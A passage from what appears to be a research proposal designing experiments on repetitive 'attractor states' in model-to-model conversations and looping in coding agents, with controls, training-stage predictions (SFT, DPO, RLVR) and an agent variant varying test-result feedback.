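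Researchers should also train every version several times with different random seeds. Two hundred conversations can accurately measure the habits of one checkpoint, but they can't show whether another run of the same training would produce the same habits. Repeated runs would take a lot of compute for a large model, so researchers might start with a model of a few billion parameters and then check the main comparison at a larger size.

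All the versions must also be able to converse in the same format. A plain script, with the speaker's name before each message, would suit a base model better than a chat template. The software would stop the model when it began to write the other speaker's name. A few excerpts from human conversations could show the base model what to do, but they should vary between runs so that they don't determine how the conversations end. Researchers should test the chatbots with both this script and their normal template to measure how much the format matters.

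### Controls and predictions

Several controls would show what the loop itself contributes:

- **Shuffled turns:** Putting a finished transcript's messages in random order shows whether a measure detects a development over time or just a narrow range of messages.
- **No feedback:** The model writes 30 separate replies to the opening prompt. If these are as similar as the endings of conversations, diversity loss could explain the similarity.
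- **Monologue:** One model continues its own text. If it settles in the same way, a second speaker isn't necessary.
- **Human dialogue:** Pairs of people chat for 30 turns from the same prompts, and have to keep replying. They may also run out of things to say and exchange farewells.
- **Matched length:** Researchers compare the same number of tokens from each model, since longer texts have more chances to repeat.

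For every version, researchers should report separately how often conversations settle, what they settle on and how often they return after an interruption. The candidate causes then make different predictions:

| Main cause | Versions that should have attractor states | A change that should weaken them |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Those with DPO, but not SFT alone or SFT and RLVR | Choosing the preferred responses by coin toss |
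| SFT | SFT and every later version | Using different SFT examples |
| RLVR | Those with RLVR, with or without DPO | Stopping RLVR earlier |
| Self-conditioning | All of them, including the base model | Hiding the models' earlier messages |
| Prompt or harness | Any of them, but only in some set-ups | Changing the prompt or letting models leave |

The results may not fit just one row. For example, if 70% of conversations settle both in the base model and after DPO, but only those after DPO mostly end in thanks, preference training has changed what conversations settle on but not how often they settle.

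### The same experiment with agents

Researchers could also test agents, using the same checkpoints on a task such as repairing a program that fails its tests. In one condition, the agent would receive the real test results. In a second, the model would predict the results and the harness would treat its predictions as real, so the agent would receive no new information from outside. In a third, the agent would receive real results from someone else's program, which would be new information but useless for the repair.

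If new text is enough to prevent loops, the useless results should work nearly as well as the real ones. They might work better for a while, as false reports did in Zenkri and Brock's lockbox puzzle. If agents need accurate information to get unstuck, only the real results should help. All agents should keep their full history, because losing the record of finished actions can cause loops by itself.

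Preference training could make an agent less responsive to evidence without making it repeat itself more when it receives no outside input. In that case, the SFT and DPO versions would loop equally often when given their own predictions of the test results, but the DPO version would loop more often when given the real results. Researchers should count solved tasks separately from loops, since an agent can loop less without solving more tasks.
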